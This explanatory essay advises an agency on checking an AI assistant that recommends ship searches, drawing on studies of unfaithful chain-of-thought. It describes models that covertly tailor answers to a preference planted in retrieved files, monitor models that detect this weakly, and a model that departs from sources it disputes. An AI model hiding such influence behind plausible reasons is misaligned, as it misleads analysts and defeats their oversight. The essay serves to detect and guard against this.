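The assistant found the chief's opinion in the file rather than in the analyst's request, which seems to make its influence harder to see. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 downloadable models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added signs of what the user would like to hear, drawn from invented emails, notes and browsing histories. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in material the model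 seemed to have retrieved with a tool.

For all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to include a decision to suit the user when the user's preference appeared in retrieved text than when it appeared in the user's message. The share of answers that matched the preference without any such decision in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for retrieved text.

Part of this gap may be coincidence. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. But each question had two sides, so a model that ignored the cue could still have picked the user's side by chance. If models ignored retrieved cues more often, more of these chance matches would appear among the retrieved cues.

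Telling models to attribute every relevant fact to its source worked poorly as a remedy. It narrowed the gap for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning disclosed less about preferences in the user's own message.

A second model was not a dependable check either. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score transcripts for signs of tailoring. Given one transcript with tailoring and one without, it would score the tailored one higher a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought made no clear difference when the preference came from retrieved material.

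The agency can protect itself more simply by keeping opinions, including the SVM's score, out of what the assistant reads. If the assistant has seen the 0.79, its agreement partly reflects that score.

### What fluent reasons do to readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which users normally don't see. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, so the explanations conveyed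 little of the information in the models' probabilities.

Longer explanations made matters slightly worse. In a second set of experiments, people were more confident after reading long explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words long, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence level, in about nine words.

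Readers did better when the wording matched the model's own probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared on the answers most likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting matching cases from their existing data, without running a new test, and people's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and the models, which included GPT-3.5, are long out of date. A customs analyst knows more about ships than these participants knew about physics, but a newer model that writes better could easily make the problem worse.

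Explanations also compete with the evidence for a reader's attention. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with a language model's verdict and two documents they could click to open. The model was right about half of the claims. For each claim, people either used the model's verdict or asked for more research. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty.

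People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and written explanations did not significantly change these rates. But 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had one. Many people apparently read the explanation instead of some of the evidence.

Participants who based more of their decisions on the evidence reported less trust in the system, and those who made more use of the explanations reported more trust. Both links were weak, and neither shows which came first. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust sometimes led to checking. Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents improved decisions. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign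 that a document was reliable.

A reader may also favour an assistant because it argues the way they do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a presentation. They used a questionnaire about values to predict which option each person would favour, and for what kind of reason. One AI adviser matched both the option and the reasons, one only the option, and one only the reasons.

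When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option 40% of the time. They picked the one that matched both their reasons and their option 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their option 29% of the time. The preference weakened when people chose advisers for new tasks. People also turned down all three advisers more often when choosing one to act for them (38% of choices) than when choosing one for advice (12%).

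These dilemmas have no right answers, and the researchers used the questionnaire to infer what people would decide without asking them. The study therefore can't show whether anyone relied on an adviser appropriately. It suggests that the customs analyst may like an assistant that reasons from tracks and port records, as she does, even when it is wrong. It also suggests that she might listen to a case against her own view if it starts from evidence she respects.

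### Holding the assistant to the analyst's standards

Analysts already have rules for judging a written argument. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a Belfer Center report on Directive 203, examines what two of those rules would require of a language model. McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, chose these two partly because an agency could test them with a simple tool and a sample set of documents.

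The first rule is to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. To say that the suspect drove "evasively" is to interpret that report. The tool should first give the team's observations, with a citation so that the analyst can find them. It can then add that such driving may indicate counter-surveillance, again with a citation. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should change its conclusion.

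The second rule is to weigh alternatives. The tool has to offer another plausible explanation, state what that explanation assumes, and say why it is weaker than the first. For the bulk carrier, a paragraph that met both rules would contain these parts:

| Part | What the assistant might write | What the analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The track shows no signal between 02:00 and 12:00 | The track itself |
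| Assumption | The receivers were working, so the ship stopped transmitting | Whether the same receivers picked up other ships |
| Judgement | The silence may have hidden a meeting with another vessel | Whether "may" fits the record, in which 18% of similar ships carried contraband |
| Alternative | The transmitter failed; this is weaker because the file contains no repair record | Whether a repair record exists outside the file |

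McMahon proposes this as a test but reports no results for any model, so an agency should run it on the model it plans to use. The agency could give the assistant old ship files, count the sentences that mix fact with interpretation, and then add a late repair record to see whether the conclusion changes.

It should include some files that contain lies. Intelligence analysts often need an accurate summary of a false statement, because what a smuggler or a hostile government claims is itself evidence. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handle sources they dispute. In 65.1% of one Claude model's chains of thought about such sources, and 96.7% of those on sensitive social and safety topics, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o, an older model, more often departed from the source without saying so, while its reasoning discussed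 the document's structure. An analyst who read the Claude model's reasoning would at least see the disagreement, but she might mistake it for good judgement and forget that she had asked for a summary.

An assistant could meet both rules and still give an unfaithful account of its reasoning, since it can list assumptions that played no part in its answer. One reply is that this doesn't matter, because Directive 203 sets standards for what analysts write, and human analysts can also be wrong about why they believe something. On this view, if the ship was silent, the receivers were working and the innocent explanations fail, the case for a search is sound whatever produced the paragraph.

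This reply holds for the facts in the paragraph but not for the ones left out. An assistant swayed by the chief's email may mention the silence and omit a storm warning, and checking the silence will not reveal the omission. Unfaithful reasons are also a poor guide to the next case. The analyst would expect the assistant to flag ships that go silent, when it is flagging ships that the chief dislikes.

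McMahon concludes that the analyst has to remain accountable. The report proposes amending the directive to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. By then, the CIA's open-source branch had already launched a ChatGPT-style tool to give analysts better access to public material, and the FBI was using AI to evaluate and prioritise tips. McMahon also points out that an analyst may not know that an AI tool produced the findings she is working from.

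### Checking an answer before passing it on

The analyst should start by opening every source the assistant cites to check that it exists, that it supports the assistant's sentence, and that its next paragraph does not contradict that sentence. The agency can make her much more likely to do this by displaying the documents beside the answer. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, whereas about two-thirds of their own participants opened every document.

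She can then test the stated reason by changing the factor it cites. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that does this automatically. In one case, a model called Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce, making the error in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, which showed that the original names had been causing it.

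For the bulk carrier, the analyst could run the assistant ten times on the file and ten times on each of two altered copies:

| Version of the file | Runs that recommend a search |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 |
| Ten-hour silence removed | 8 of 10 |
| Silence restored, chief's email removed | 2 of 10 |

In this invented case, the email drives the recommendation and the silence hardly affects it. The analyst should disregard the assistant's recommendation, but she still has the silence, and last year's trial still supports a search. She needs several runs because a model's output can vary from one run to the next. Karvonen and colleagues counted a change as real only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as negligible if the rate moved by 15 or less. She should also change one thing at a time, or she won't know which change made the difference.

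Nobody will do this for forty ships a day, but an agency could do it for a monthly sample and for any case with serious consequences. Karvonen and colleagues put the computing cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, at one to two dollars. They warn that the explanations their system writes afterwards are often compelling but probably wrong in part, so they rely on the measured changes. They also tried three techniques for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI system predict which changes would matter. An agency should therefore be sceptical of a supplier who offers such a technique as a substitute for the experiments.

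To find what the assistant left out, the analyst can ask it for the strongest case that the ship is innocent. She should ask in a new session, so that the first answer is not in its context. A language model can write a persuasive case for almost anything, so a persuasive case is not evidence of innocence. The new case is useful only if it contains a fact that she can check and had not considered, such as a storm warning for the hours of silence.

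Finally, the agency should keep a record of the assistant's probabilities and what the searches found. The analyst can ask the assistant for a probability and write it down before each search. The record is needed because *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that language models' confidence judgements were about as accurate as people's and, like people's, tended to be too high. The models also did not consistently adjust their judgements with experience. Suppose the assistant gives 60 ships a probability of 70 to 80% in a year, officers search them all, and 15 are carrying contraband. The analyst then knows to read "75%" from this assistant as about 25%, which is still well above the 10% threshold for a search.

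The record has to come from new cases. DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts*, an article sponsored by the defence contractor GDIT, suggests feeding a model historical data, such as data from the Cuban Missile Crisis, and comparing its output with what happened. This could work for a model that has only the data it is given, but a language model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of how the crisis ended.

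The agency should also compare the assistant with the SVM on the same arrivals. If the SVM alone would have picked out the same 15 smugglers with no more wasted searches, the assistant may save the analyst some typing, but its recommendations add nothing to the SVM's score. Each entry should include the model version, because one version's track record may not hold for the next.
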